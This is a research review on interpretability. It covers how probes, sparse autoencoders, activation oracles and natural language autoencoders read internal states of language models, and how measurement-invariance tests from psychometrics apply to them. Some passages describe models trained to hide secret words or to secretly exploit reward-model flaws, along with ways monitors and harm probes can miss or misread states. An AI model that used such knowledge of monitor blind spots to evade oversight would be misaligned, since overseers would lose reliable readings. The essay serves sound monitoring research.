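Ferrara found cosines of 0.63 to 0.73 between pain directions built from first-person and third-person sentences. If the two directions, scaled to unit length, have one component in common and their remaining components are orthogonal to it and to each other, the common component accounts for about two thirds of each direction's squared length. Noise also lowers the cosine, so researchers should compare it with the cosine between directions built from two halves of the same set of sentences.

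The possible interpretations make different predictions.

| What the direction represents | Expected result |
|---|---|
| An emotion in the text, whoever has it | Similar directions and scores for all three owners |
| The emotion of whoever speaks next | The assistant's misfortune scores highest before the assistant's turn, and the user's before the user's turn |
| The assistant's own emotion | The assistant's misfortune scores highest before either turn, but less so in fiction |

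Researchers would need to fix the layers in advance or report all of them, given how much Ferrara's results changed with depth.

The design would show whose emotion a direction represents, but a model could represent the assistant's fear merely as a fact about a character called the assistant. The next step would be to repeat the zone and tool tests twice, once with only the part of the direction specific to the assistant and once with only the part specific to a third person. If only the assistant's part changed the model's choices, that would be good evidence of a functional state. If both parts worked equally well, as Maya's visits did, the direction would look more like a general concept of good and bad.

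## Do methods that need no labelled prompts avoid the problem?

Every readout discussed so far started from texts that researchers had sorted into groups, and many of the problems came from differences between the groups other than the intended one. With some methods, researchers can instead search for structure in activations from unsorted text, or use a second model to describe activations in words. They still have to choose the texts, and they usually need more texts to work out what they have found.

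### One neuron, several meanings

The simplest approach is to take one of the numbers in an activation, often called a neuron, and find the texts in a corpus that give it the highest values. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) did this with the 768 numbers in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about what songs meant. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages described events on particular dates, and those from novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

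Each of these corpora, used alone, would have suggested a clear but different meaning from the others. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-scoring or random. They agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top-scoring sets and 14% of the random sets. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four corpora. Randomly chosen directions produced patterns just as often as neurons did.

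Bolukbasi and colleagues' main explanation is that sentences at the far end of any direction tend to be close neighbours in activation space, so they resemble one another even if the direction doesn't represent what they share. Different corpora occupy different regions of the space, so the sentences at the far end differ between corpora.

Some meanings held across corpora. In any single corpus, between 23% and 30% of the pairings of a neuron with a common word showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less frequent as the neuron's value rose. Only 1.9% of pairings showed a trend in all four corpora. That is far above chance, which would give 1.7% in one corpus and almost none in all four, but it means that fewer than one in ten of the trends found in a single corpus held in all four.

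*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used The Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and checked that the texts that activated each neuron most strongly came from at least two of them. This makes the patterns found in those texts less likely to be peculiar to one source, but the texts still show only the extreme of each neuron's activation range.

### Finding truth from consistency alone

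Contrast-consistent search, which *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced, fits a truth probe without knowing which statements are true. Researchers add "Yes" and then "No" to each question and run both versions through the model. They standardise the activations for the two answers separately, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's probabilities that "Yes" and "No" are correct, training minimises

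[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can have zero loss without tracking truth. It can instead track any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they mention an animal, by giving p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to the questions that have the property and the reverse to the rest. The proof doesn't show that training a linear probe would lead to such a solution, so they also ran experiments.

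In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, had instead learned to identify the added word. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the answer.

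A probe trained with labels worked well in all these experiments. Suppose that positive and negative reviews are 2 apart along one axis, and that prompts with "Banana" and "Shed" are 3 apart along another. Each word appears equally often with positive and negative reviews, so it cancels out of the difference of means, which is (2,0). An unlabelled method that looks for the direction of greatest variation finds the axis separating the two words, because two equal groups 3 apart have a variance of 2.25 and two groups 2 apart have a variance of 1. Removing the labels can therefore make a readout more sensitive to the prompt, because the method may pick out a feature unrelated to the state.

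The wording of the prompt also affects the results. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probes were more accurate when the prompt told Chinchilla to interpret each question literally. A researcher can use labelled answers to choose the better prompt, but this makes the method more dependent on labels. It already needs some to identify which probe output means "true", because the loss is the same if true and false are swapped.

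Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, offer a way to test such probes. They paired harmful statements with safe ones, either by adding "not" or by writing a separate statement on the same topic. Their contradiction index measures how far a probe accepts or rejects both statements in a pair:

p(safe, yes) · p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no) · p(harmful, no).

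If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.92 for the safe statement and 0.14 for the harmful one, with the remainder going to "No" in each case, the index is 0.20. If the two "Yes" probabilities are 0.85 and 0.88, the index is 0.77. In larger models, the index differed by an average of 0.073 between the two ways of writing pairs, but by 0.322 when the meaningless string "ttt" replaced "not". The probes therefore respond to negation and are fairly stable when the pairs are reworded.

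That stability is partly a result of selection, because Sadiekh and colleagues left out models whose probes never reached an accuracy of 0.625. Even in the larger models, only 52% of layers passed that threshold. The test also can't distinguish the model's view from Alice's. A probe that tracked what most people consider acceptable would also treat a statement and its negation consistently.

### What a sparse autoencoder learns from its corpus

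A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction, and each f is the strength of that direction in the text and is usually zero. Training adjusts the dictionary to reconstruct the activations accurately while using few directions at a time. *Position* (2025) justifies this restriction on the grounds that a dataset may cover many concepts, but a single sentence usually contains only a few. Researchers then name each direction, or feature, often by reading the texts that activate it most. This can produce the same illusion as with BERT's neurons.

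Correlations in an unlabelled corpus can still end up in the features. Suppose that, as in set B of the first example, every text with the state is multiple-choice and has activation (2,3), and every other text is at (0,0). A dictionary with separate directions for state and format needs two features for each text with the state. A dictionary with a single mixed direction needs only one and reconstructs the activations equally well, so training favours the mixed direction. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports a milder form of this in simulated data. When one feature tended to occur with others, the directions learned for those others included part of its direction. This mixing did not occur when the features were uncorrelated. The paper links the problem to a poor choice of how many features may be active at once, so choosing a better number may reduce it.

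Sparse autoencoders may also miss rare states. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) finds that they become organised around the most common word sequences in their input and reconstruct those best. If the model seldom represents that it is being tested while reading the corpus, a separate feature for that state would do little to reduce the autoencoder's training loss.

The 2024 post *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that an autoencoder trained on The Pile couldn't express a small Qwen chat model's refusal direction with a few interpretable features. One trained on chat data did better, and its features were more useful for steering refusals.

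Two autoencoders can also differ for reasons unrelated to the corpus. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights and found that just 30% of the features in one Llama 3 8B autoencoder were shared between runs. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, measured how this share varies with the corpus, counting two features as shared if their directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. On Pythia 2.8B, two autoencoders with different starting weights shared 29% of their features when trained on text the model had generated, but 13% when trained on FLAN, a collection of instructions. Web text from The Pile gave a higher share than self-generated text in all five models where they compared the two.

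Cho and colleagues' results show that the corpus affects how reproducible the features are, but not how much features differ between corpora. Measuring that requires comparing the share of features found with both of two corpora to the share found from both of two sets of starting weights on the same corpus. If the first share is 25% and the second is 30%, the corpus explains little of the disagreement.

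Researchers also tend to go back to labelled texts when they want a feature for a particular state. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* examined features of Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. The features transferred inconsistently to other datasets, and ordinary probes did better within a dataset.

### When an oracle misses what it was trained on

An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations inserted into its prompt and answers questions about them, such as "What is the secret word in this text?" Researchers usually make one by training a copy of the model they want to read. The training requires questions with known answers, but no contrast set for the state of interest.

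Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested how the activations an oracle is trained on affect its answers. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book") without saying it. They then trained one oracle on each copy's activations and a base oracle on the original model's activations, using the same questions throughout. Each oracle trained on a copy was worst at reading that copy.

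| Source of the oracle's training activations | How often it named the secret word |
|---|---|
| Original model | 94% |
| Copy with a different secret word | 71% |
| Copy with the same secret word | 35% |

The secret word could still be read from the activations. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's training from layers 18 to 23, the probability of the right word rose by a factor of 1.5 to 3. A likely explanation is that the secret word was present throughout training but never helped to answer a question, so the oracle learned to ignore it.

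The blind spot also appeared in a model with two secret words, "leaf" and "moon". "Moon" was easier to read with every oracle, so the trained oracles are best compared with the base oracle. When the model was giving hints, the base oracle gave "leaf" a probability of 0.060 and "moon" 0.320. The oracle trained on "leaf" gave them 0.011 and 0.239, a proportionally larger drop for "leaf". The oracle trained on "moon" lowered "moon" to 0.143 and left "leaf" almost unchanged.

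Changing the texts used to collect activations seems to have mattered less. Bersia and Gaintseva recorded activations in five conditions: while a copy gave a hint, answered a demand to reveal the word, processed a fixed neutral reply, responded to a request to think about the word silently, or answered an unrelated question. They tested transfer between the first four, and report that linear probes trained to identify the word in one condition worked well in the others. The probes could partly have been identifying the copy instead of the word, because the same copies appeared in every condition. But they also transferred between copies trained to give hints and separate copies trained to refuse, which is better evidence that they identified the word.

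### Descriptions without questions

Natural language autoencoders don't need questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true or readable descriptions.

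The descriptions are readable because, in an earlier stage, both copies learn from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and they acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. About 95% of their corpus resembled the general text used to pretrain models. The finished descriptions often contain false details, but their broad themes are more reliable.

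A topic missing from the corpus seems to matter less for a natural language autoencoder than for a sparse autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model trained on fake documents about flaws in reward models, which score answers during training, and then trained to exploit those flaws secretly. In earlier work, a sparse autoencoder had helped investigators find the cause only when its corpus included the fake documents. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned the flaws, and sometimes named the fake study, even though its own training corpus lacked the documents. It had started as a copy of the model, so it already contained this knowledge. This is useful, but a description could therefore come from knowledge already in the copy instead of from the activation. The layer also mattered, since descriptions from a version trained on a later layer never mentioned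 reward models.

They also used the descriptions to measure awareness of being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware if the description of any token indicated awareness. If each description had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, this rule would wrongly flag 39% of transcripts. It actually flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were about designing evaluations. The descriptions may therefore have reflected the topic of the conversation rather than the model's view of its situation, just as an emotion readout can reflect a character's fear rather than the model's own.

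The measure changed as expected when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made prompts more realistic or steered the model towards awareness of being tested. But they built the steering direction by contrasting a prompt that announced a test with a matched control, so one of the main checks on the description method used a contrast set even though the method itself needs none.

### Do these tools add anything to the transcript?

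In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools help explain what a model does. Their system, CHIVE, finds unexpected behaviour, such as a coding mistake, then edits the prompt and samples new responses to measure whether the behaviour changes. This measurement doesn't depend on any theory of the model's internal states.

A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original transcript and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could also query the activations five times with an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None outperformed the version that was given only the transcript, across two target models and three families of predictor.

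The tools sometimes provided useful clues, but they also missed relevant information or misled the predictor. Their descriptions usually covered both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. The result shows that these tools need the same text-only baseline as a probe, because a plausible description may contain nothing that a reader couldn't infer from the transcript. It doesn't show that the tools can't detect hidden states, since most of the behaviours were simple and auditors often want to know what a model believed instead of what caused its answer.

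None of these methods removes the dependence on inputs. Contrast-consistent search still depends directly on the prompt, while the others move much of the dependence to the corpus used for interpretation or training. Natural language autoencoders go furthest towards removing the dependence, since one revealed a topic missing from its corpus. A shared corpus has a practical advantage, because groups that download the same trained tool get the same readout, which they may not if they write their own contrast sets. But their agreement is weaker evidence, because any gap in the tool's training affects every group.

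## Can tests of measurement invariance be applied to activations?

A readout's scores may not mean the same thing on every kind of text. A score of 2 might indicate a strong state in plain prose and no state in a multiple-choice question. Psychologists face a similar problem when they give one questionnaire to people in different countries, and they have developed tests of measurement invariance to check whether the scores are comparable.

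### Equal states should give equal scores

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, set out the condition behind these tests, using a definition he credited to Gideon Mellenbergh. Suppose x is an observed score, w is the amount of the property that the test measures, and v is the group a person belongs to. The test is measurement invariant if

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w),

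where F is the distribution of scores. Once we know how much of the property someone has, their group should tell us nothing more about the score they are likely to get. The groups can still have different average scores. One country may be happier than another, but two equally happy people should have the same chance of each score wherever they live.

Nobody can observe the property directly, so researchers usually rely on the factor model

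x = τ + λξ + ε.

Here x is the score on one indicator, such as a question, and ξ is the person's level of the property. The loading λ is how much the score rises when ξ rises by one unit. The intercept τ is the expected score when ξ is zero, and ε is random error. Each indicator has its own loading and intercept, but all indicators share the same ξ.

Meredith's data show how an intercept can differ between groups. He analysed 12 cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men. The two groups differed on a test of general information by an amount that the abilities shared among the tests didn't explain, almost certainly because the men had more education. Someone who compared the groups' abilities using only that test would have mistaken the effect of schooling for a difference in ability.

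### Four levels of invariance

Researchers test measurement invariance in stages, each of which requires more of the measurement model to be equal across groups. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) lists the comparisons that each stage allows.

| Level | What must be equal across groups | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which indicators measure which property | Nothing yet |
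| Metric | Also the loadings | Unstandardised associations with other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Also group averages |
| Strict | Also the error variances | The same as scalar |

With metric invariance, researchers can compare how much happiness changes with income in two countries, because a unit of happiness moves the scores equally in both. Comparing average happiness also requires scalar invariance, because without it people in one country may give higher ratings than equally happy people in the other.

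To test a level, researchers fit one model in which the relevant parameters can differ between groups and another in which they must be equal. If requiring equality hardly worsens the fit, they accept it. The traditional criterion is a chi-square test, but in a large sample it rejects equality even when the differences are trivial. Many researchers therefore use the comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better a model fits than one in which the indicators are unrelated. They accept equality if the CFI drops by no more than about 0.01.

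*Determinants of higher education teachers' intention to use technology-based exams* gives two further limits, both from work by Chen. The root mean square error of approximation, a measure of misfit that allows for a model's complexity, should change by no more than 0.015. The standardised root mean square residual, which summarises the gaps between observed and predicted correlations, should change by no more than 0.030 in the metric test and 0.015 in the scalar and strict tests.

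The result can depend on the criterion used. *Eastern African expressions of suffering* tested a trauma questionnaire in four countries. The CFI was 0.95 for the configural model, 0.94 with equal loadings, 0.93 with some intercepts also equal and 0.88 with equal error variances. The study concluded that metric and partial scalar invariance held but strict invariance didn't. But making the loadings equal raised chi-square by 99 for 30 restrictions, and a rise of 44 would be significant at the 5% level. A researcher who relied on chi-square would have stopped at configural invariance. *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting* (Putnick and Bornstein, 2016) found that studies reporting alternatives to chi-square also tended to report higher levels of invariance.

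Hayduk (2016) argues in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments* that researchers often fail to test the configural model properly. Equal loadings on a proposed factor mean little if that factor doesn't explain the answers in either group.

When an equality fails for only a few indicators, researchers can let those differ and keep the rest equal, which gives partial invariance. *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS* compared the same people's answers over six months. On a scale of negative emotion, the intercept for "scared" fell from 2.51 to 2.14 and that for "distressed" from 2.60 to 2.28. People with the same overall level of negative emotion therefore gave these two words lower ratings later in the study. The scale reached partial scalar invariance once these two intercepts were allowed to differ over time.

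Some methodologists consider two indicators with equal loadings and intercepts enough for comparing averages, though Leitgöb and colleagues cite simulations both for and against this view. Leitgöb and colleagues also describe methods that don't require exact equality. A Bayesian method allows many small differences between groups, while another method, called alignment, assumes that most parameters are equal and a few differ.

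### Is the requirement too strict?

Full invariance rarely holds in survey data, and some researchers blame the tests. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, argue that much non-invariance comes from the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends. Answers to a yes-or-no question have a variance of 0.25 if half of a country's people agree, but only about 0.05 if 95% agree. The smaller variance limits how much answers to different questions can vary together, even if everyone understands the questions in the same way.

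The same problem can affect probes that report probabilities. A logistic probe computes a score and then converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. Scores of −1 and 1 become probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73, while scores of 2 and 4 become 0.88 and 0.98. Both pairs of scores differ by 2, but the probabilities differ by 0.46 in the first pair and 0.10 in the second. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the unconverted scores, which have no upper or lower limit.

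Welzel also objects to judging a measure mainly by whether its items fit together. In a response published by Rudnev (2016) in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel gives more weight to "external linkages", meaning correlations with things the property should predict. On this view, a measure of values can be useful even if its items don't correlate strongly, because the items together define the score. Psychometricians call such a measure formative, and they call a measure reflective when the property causes the answers, as the factor model assumes.

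In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reply that Welzel and colleagues give too little reason to treat values as formative, and that checking scores against outside variables already assumes the scores are comparable. In *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) agree that researchers can apply invariance tests too narrowly, but argue that finding the expected correlations doesn't rule out bias.

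Welzel's critics are right about levels. If every score in one country is 1.5 points too high, the correlation between score and income within that country doesn't change. Correlations across countries between average score and average income are more informative because haphazard shifts would weaken them, but a shift that rose with income would strengthen them.

Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke argue instead that a valid comparison between groups doesn't always require invariance. This is easiest to accept when the goal is to compare averages over a fixed list of questions. An exam mark is still meaningful if students from one school do unusually well on one question, because that question is part of the exam. A researcher could likewise define a model's score as its average over 36 named framings. Comparing two models' scores would then be valid, but only for those framings. To conclude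 that one model is more aware of being tested, the researcher would still need evidence that the framings measure awareness equally well in both models.

### What the levels mean for a readout

When the tests are applied to activations, texts replace the people who answer a survey, and collection conditions, such as a format, a framing or a preceding conversation, replace their countries. Several readouts of the same state, built with different contrast sets or framings, replace the survey questions. The loading is then how strongly a readout's score responds to the state, and the intercept is the score when the state is absent.

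Suppose some texts have a state of 0 and others a state of 2, and a monitor flags any text scoring above 1. The table shows the scores under four conditions, ignoring random error.

| Condition | Intercept τ | Loading λ | Score at state 0 | Score at state 2 | Ranking | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Correct | State 2 only |
| B | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | Correct | Both |
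| C | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 | Reversed | Neither |
| D | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | Correct | Neither |

A and B have metric but not scalar invariance. In both, the readout ranks texts perfectly and the gap between the two kinds of text is 2. But with equal numbers of each kind, the average score is 1 in A and 2.5 in B, so a researcher comparing averages would wrongly conclude that B strengthens the state. The monitor would also flag every text in B.

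Condition D fails even metric invariance with A, but the AUC is still 1, so an unchanged AUC doesn't establish metric invariance. It shows only that the loading is positive and has kept its size relative to the random error. If the loading and the spread of errors both doubled, the AUC would stay the same.

Survey researchers often skip strict invariance because they don't need it to compare averages, but it matters for a monitor with a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 unit above the mean score of texts without the state, and errors in condition A follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The monitor flags 2.3% of those texts. In another condition with the same loading and intercept but a standard deviation of 1, it flags 15.9%. Meredith raised a similar concern about hiring, since two equally qualified applicants can have different chances of passing if a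 test is noisier for one group.

An unwanted feature in the text can change both the intercept and the loading. Suppose a readout responds to the state with a loading of 1 and to a feature z with a loading of k. If z averages a + bξ in some condition, the expected score is

ξ + k(a + bξ) = ka + (1 + kb)ξ.

The intercept is ka and the loading is 1 + kb. If every text in a condition is multiple-choice, the format adds the same amount to every score, which changes only the intercept, as in B. If the feature becomes weaker as the state becomes stronger, b is negative and the loading shrinks. With k = 1 and b = −2, the loading is −1, as in C. This is probably why four lie detectors reversed on von Klinski and colleagues' formatting test, where the correct answers disobeyed an instruction. Meredith noted that a question in a questionnaire can similarly appear biased when groups differ in some minor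 factor.

The sign can also reverse because of how researchers process activations. *Don't Ask* (2026) built probes from answers that models gave under two opposite system prompts. In Gemma 3, a single coordinate accounts for much of the variance in activations. Without a normalisation step, the separation between the two groups of answers collapsed or reversed over whole ranges of layers.

Something like condition B also occurs in models' answers. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models choices between two acceptable actions that reflected different cultural values. The models' ranking stayed stable across roles, topics, languages and sampling temperatures, while their absolute scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. In clinical testing, such shifts can lead to wrong diagnoses. The editorial *Clinical Psychometrics* describes a simulation in which a test without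 invariance over-diagnosed a condition in some samples and diagnosed it almost at random in others.

### Moving a probe to a successor model

Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests are a real case to compare with these conditions. Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to two successors of that model, the developer's chat model and a distilled model. DeepSeek had made the distilled model by training the base model on reasoning written by its stronger R1 model. If a probe still works on a successor, an auditor doesn't have to collect new activations and retrain it for every release.

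Tsatsos measured how much the successors had changed by comparing the direction from safe to unsafe prompts in each pair of models. The direction rotated by 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models and by 31 to 35 degrees in the distilled ones. The table gives the AUCs of the base models' probes and how much the AUCs changed when Tsatsos applied the probes to the distilled models. In the table, OR-Bench refers to harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, from a benchmark not used to train the probes.

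| Base model | Rotation | XSTest AUC | Change | OR-Bench AUC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.878 | −0.003 | 0.747 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 0.908 | −0.011 | 0.669 | +0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.899 | +0.003 | 0.702 | +0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.931 | +0.010 | 0.840 | −0.015 |

In the chat models, the changes ranged from −0.006 to +0.027 on XSTest and from +0.011 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. The probes therefore ranked prompts about as well as before, although on XSTest the intervals for the distilled models include losses of up to 0.045.

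The rotation is not specific to harmfulness. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt began with "How", and most rotated by similar amounts. The rotation also reduces class separation less than its angle suggests. If activations in each class varied equally in all directions and rotation were the only problem, the probe would keep a share of the separation equal to the cosine of the angle, or 82% to 86% in the distilled models. It kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation may be into directions along which the prompts hardly vary, which the Mahalanobis cosine would give little weight to. This explanation is tentative because there are only four families.

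The threshold was less stable than the ranking. At the default threshold, an estimated probability of harm of one half, the probes' false-alarm rate on harmless prompts that sound harmful was 29% to 42% in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. Since the AUCs hardly changed, the harmful prompts' scores probably rose as well, which resembles condition B. A wider spread of scores could also raise the false-alarm rate, but spread alone is unlikely to raise it well above 50%.

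Changing the dataset caused larger problems than changing the model. The AUCs were much lower on OR-Bench than on XSTest, so more than the intercept must have changed. Tsatsos also set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench.

Some of that drop may come from overfitting. The default threshold of zero caught 59% to 81% of the same OR-Bench prompts, so the XSTest threshold must be above zero. But a probe with an AUC of about 0.9 on unseen XSTest prompts would normally need a threshold below zero to catch 90% of the unsafe ones, so the threshold was probably set on the probe's training prompts. A probe with thousands of weights can fit 450 training prompts so closely that they score far from its boundary, and new prompts from any source would score closer to it. Setting the threshold on held-out XSTest prompts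 would show how much of the drop comes from the change of dataset.

The false alarms are clearer evidence against invariance. In the base models, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but flagged harmless prompts that sound harmful far more often. Both groups are labeled harmless, yet their score distributions differ greatly, which violates Meredith's definition of invariance. If the probes are supposed to measure harm, sounding harmful is an unwanted feature that raises the intercept.

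Text alone can also provide some of the signal. The best classifier that read only the words or characters had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, 0.15 to 0.20 below the probes. On OR-Bench its AUC was 0.640, 0.03 to 0.20 below the probes.

### Why one probe can't identify a shifted intercept

In a single condition, a readout's average score is τ + λμ, where τ is the intercept, λ is the loading and μ is the average state. If the average score rises from 1 in condition A to 2.5 in condition B and the loading is 1 in both, the intercept may have risen by 1.5, the average state may have risen by 1.5, or both may have changed. More texts would give a more precise average but wouldn't distinguish between these explanations.

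Comparing several readouts can reveal a shifted intercept if the readouts disagree. If four readouts all average 1 in A, and one averages 2.5 in B while the others stay at 1, that one readout's intercept has probably shifted. If all four rise to 2.5, then under the factor model, the rise reflects a change in the state. But a format confound in all four contrast sets could also cause this rise. Meredith showed that some kinds of bias are statistically indistinguishable from natural differences between groups.

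The factor model also assumes that the indicators' errors are independent. Four probes that read the same activation are likely to violate this assumption, because an unusual word or a long text can affect all their scores. The factor model may then count the shared error as part of the state. Building the probes from different contrast sets reduces but doesn't remove this problem, since the probes still score the same texts.

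Researchers can estimate the intercept and loading directly if they use texts with known states, but a label is only a proxy for the state. Devbunova's labels recorded only the source of each prompt, and OR-Bench's come from a moderation process. If the labels are wrong more often in one condition than another, the readout's loading will appear to differ between the conditions even if it tracks the state equally well in both.

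The state itself may also change with the input, as when a multiple-choice format leads a model to represent the input as a likely test. For research on children's mental health, *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques* recommends measurement invariance tests only when theory and evidence suggest that the difference between conditions is irrelevant to what researchers want to measure. Reports from a parent and a teacher don't meet this requirement if the child behaves differently at home and at school. The reversed factuality readings after the conversations in Lampinen and colleagues' study are ambiguous because either the probe's loading or the model's representation of the answers may have reversed.

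A researcher also can't estimate how strongly a readout responds to a state if the state is nearly the same for all the texts in a condition. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 a personality questionnaire 100 times. A statement about being inventive had a loading of 0.25 on open-mindedness, compared with 0.60 in a human sample, so the trait explained about 6% of the variance in GPT-4's answers and 36% in people's. They conclude that the item can't measure GPT-4's personality. But the 100 runs used the same model and instructions, so open-mindedness may have varied little between them. The model gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 items.

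Sühr and colleagues also warn against assuming invariance between language models, since developers train them on different data. A test with hundreds of texts and one model supports conclusions about how that model processes similar texts, but provides little evidence about other models.

### A test that researchers could run

Factual truth is a good state to start with, because researchers can write statements whose truth doesn't depend on the format they appear in. The following procedure tests whether a truth readout works equally well in plain prose, a chat reply and a multiple-choice answer.

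1. **Choose the claim.** Ranking texts within one condition requires a positive loading. Comparing the size of an effect across conditions requires equal loadings, and comparing average states also requires equal intercepts. Using one threshold with the same error rates requires equal error variances as well.

2. **Write the same items in every condition.** Take 200 statements, half of them true, and put each one in all three formats. Don't use the readout's scores to choose items. Keeping the highest-scoring rewrites, as Xiong and colleagues did, favours texts whose random errors happen to be high. Meredith proved that strong and strict invariance fail when researchers form groups from the scores themselves.

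3. **Build at least four readouts and freeze them.** Use contrast sets that differ in topic and format, and fix the layer, pooling rule, weights and standardisation. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) takes this approach by fitting probes with one prompt and applying them unchanged to a shorter prompt and a more explicit one. Four readouts are the minimum for testing a one-factor model in a single condition, because with three the model has enough free parameters to reproduce almost any pattern of correlations. Don't standardise scores separately in each condition, since that would remove the differences in intercept and scale that the test is looking for.

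4. **Estimate the changes from known labels.** For each readout, fit

   x = τ + λξ + βg + γgξ + ε,

   where ξ is 0 for a false statement and 1 for a true one, and g is 0 in plain prose and 1 in the new format. Then β is the change in intercept and γ is the change in loading. This resembles an approach that Leitgöb and colleagues describe for finding biased questions, except that the truth labels replace the unobserved property. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and there are 100 false statements, the 95% interval for β extends about 0.28 on either side. Using the same statements in both formats will usually make it narrower.

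5. **Fit the factor model without the labels.** Test configural, metric, scalar and strict invariance in order, treating the formats as repeated measurements of the same statements. If this agrees with the previous step, the conclusion depends less on the labels. If the two disagree, the factor that the readouts share may not be truth.

6. **Judge the changes by their consequences.** With thousands of texts, a chi-square test will detect differences too small to matter. The 0.01 limit for CFI comes from research on questionnaires, so it may not suit probes. A better criterion is how much the error rates change. With a threshold of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, raising the intercept from 0 to 0.3 increases the false-alarm rate from 2.3% to 8.1%. The researcher should decide in advance how large an increase would be acceptable.

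7. **Investigate the readouts that shift.** If one readout shifts and the others don't, leave it out or give it a separate intercept, as in partial invariance. If all of them shift together, check whether the model's answers to questions about the same statements also change. If they do, the format may have changed what the model treats as true. If they don't, a shared confound is more likely.

8. **Test any correction on new texts.** If the loading is stable but the intercept isn't, subtracting the estimated shift should make the scores comparable. Check this on statements that played no part in the estimate. The correction may not work for a fourth format.

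## When two findings conflict, which one is valid?

Suppose two studies reach opposite conclusions about the same state, and tests of invariance show that their scores aren't comparable. Researchers still have to decide which conclusion to believe, if either. Psychologists have long faced this problem with properties such as anxiety, because they have no direct measurement of anxiety to check a questionnaire against.

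In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed judging a test by a network of predictions. An anxiety score, for example, should rise before an exam and correlate more strongly with other measures of anxiety than with reading speed. If a prediction fails, something is wrong with the test, the theory of anxiety or the experiment. They also pointed out that researchers validate an inference from a test rather than the test itself. Samuel Messick developed this idea in the 1980s, treating validity as a judgment about how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of a score. A vocabulary test can be valid for assigning pupils to reading classes but invalid for comparing the intelligence of native speakers and recent immigrants.

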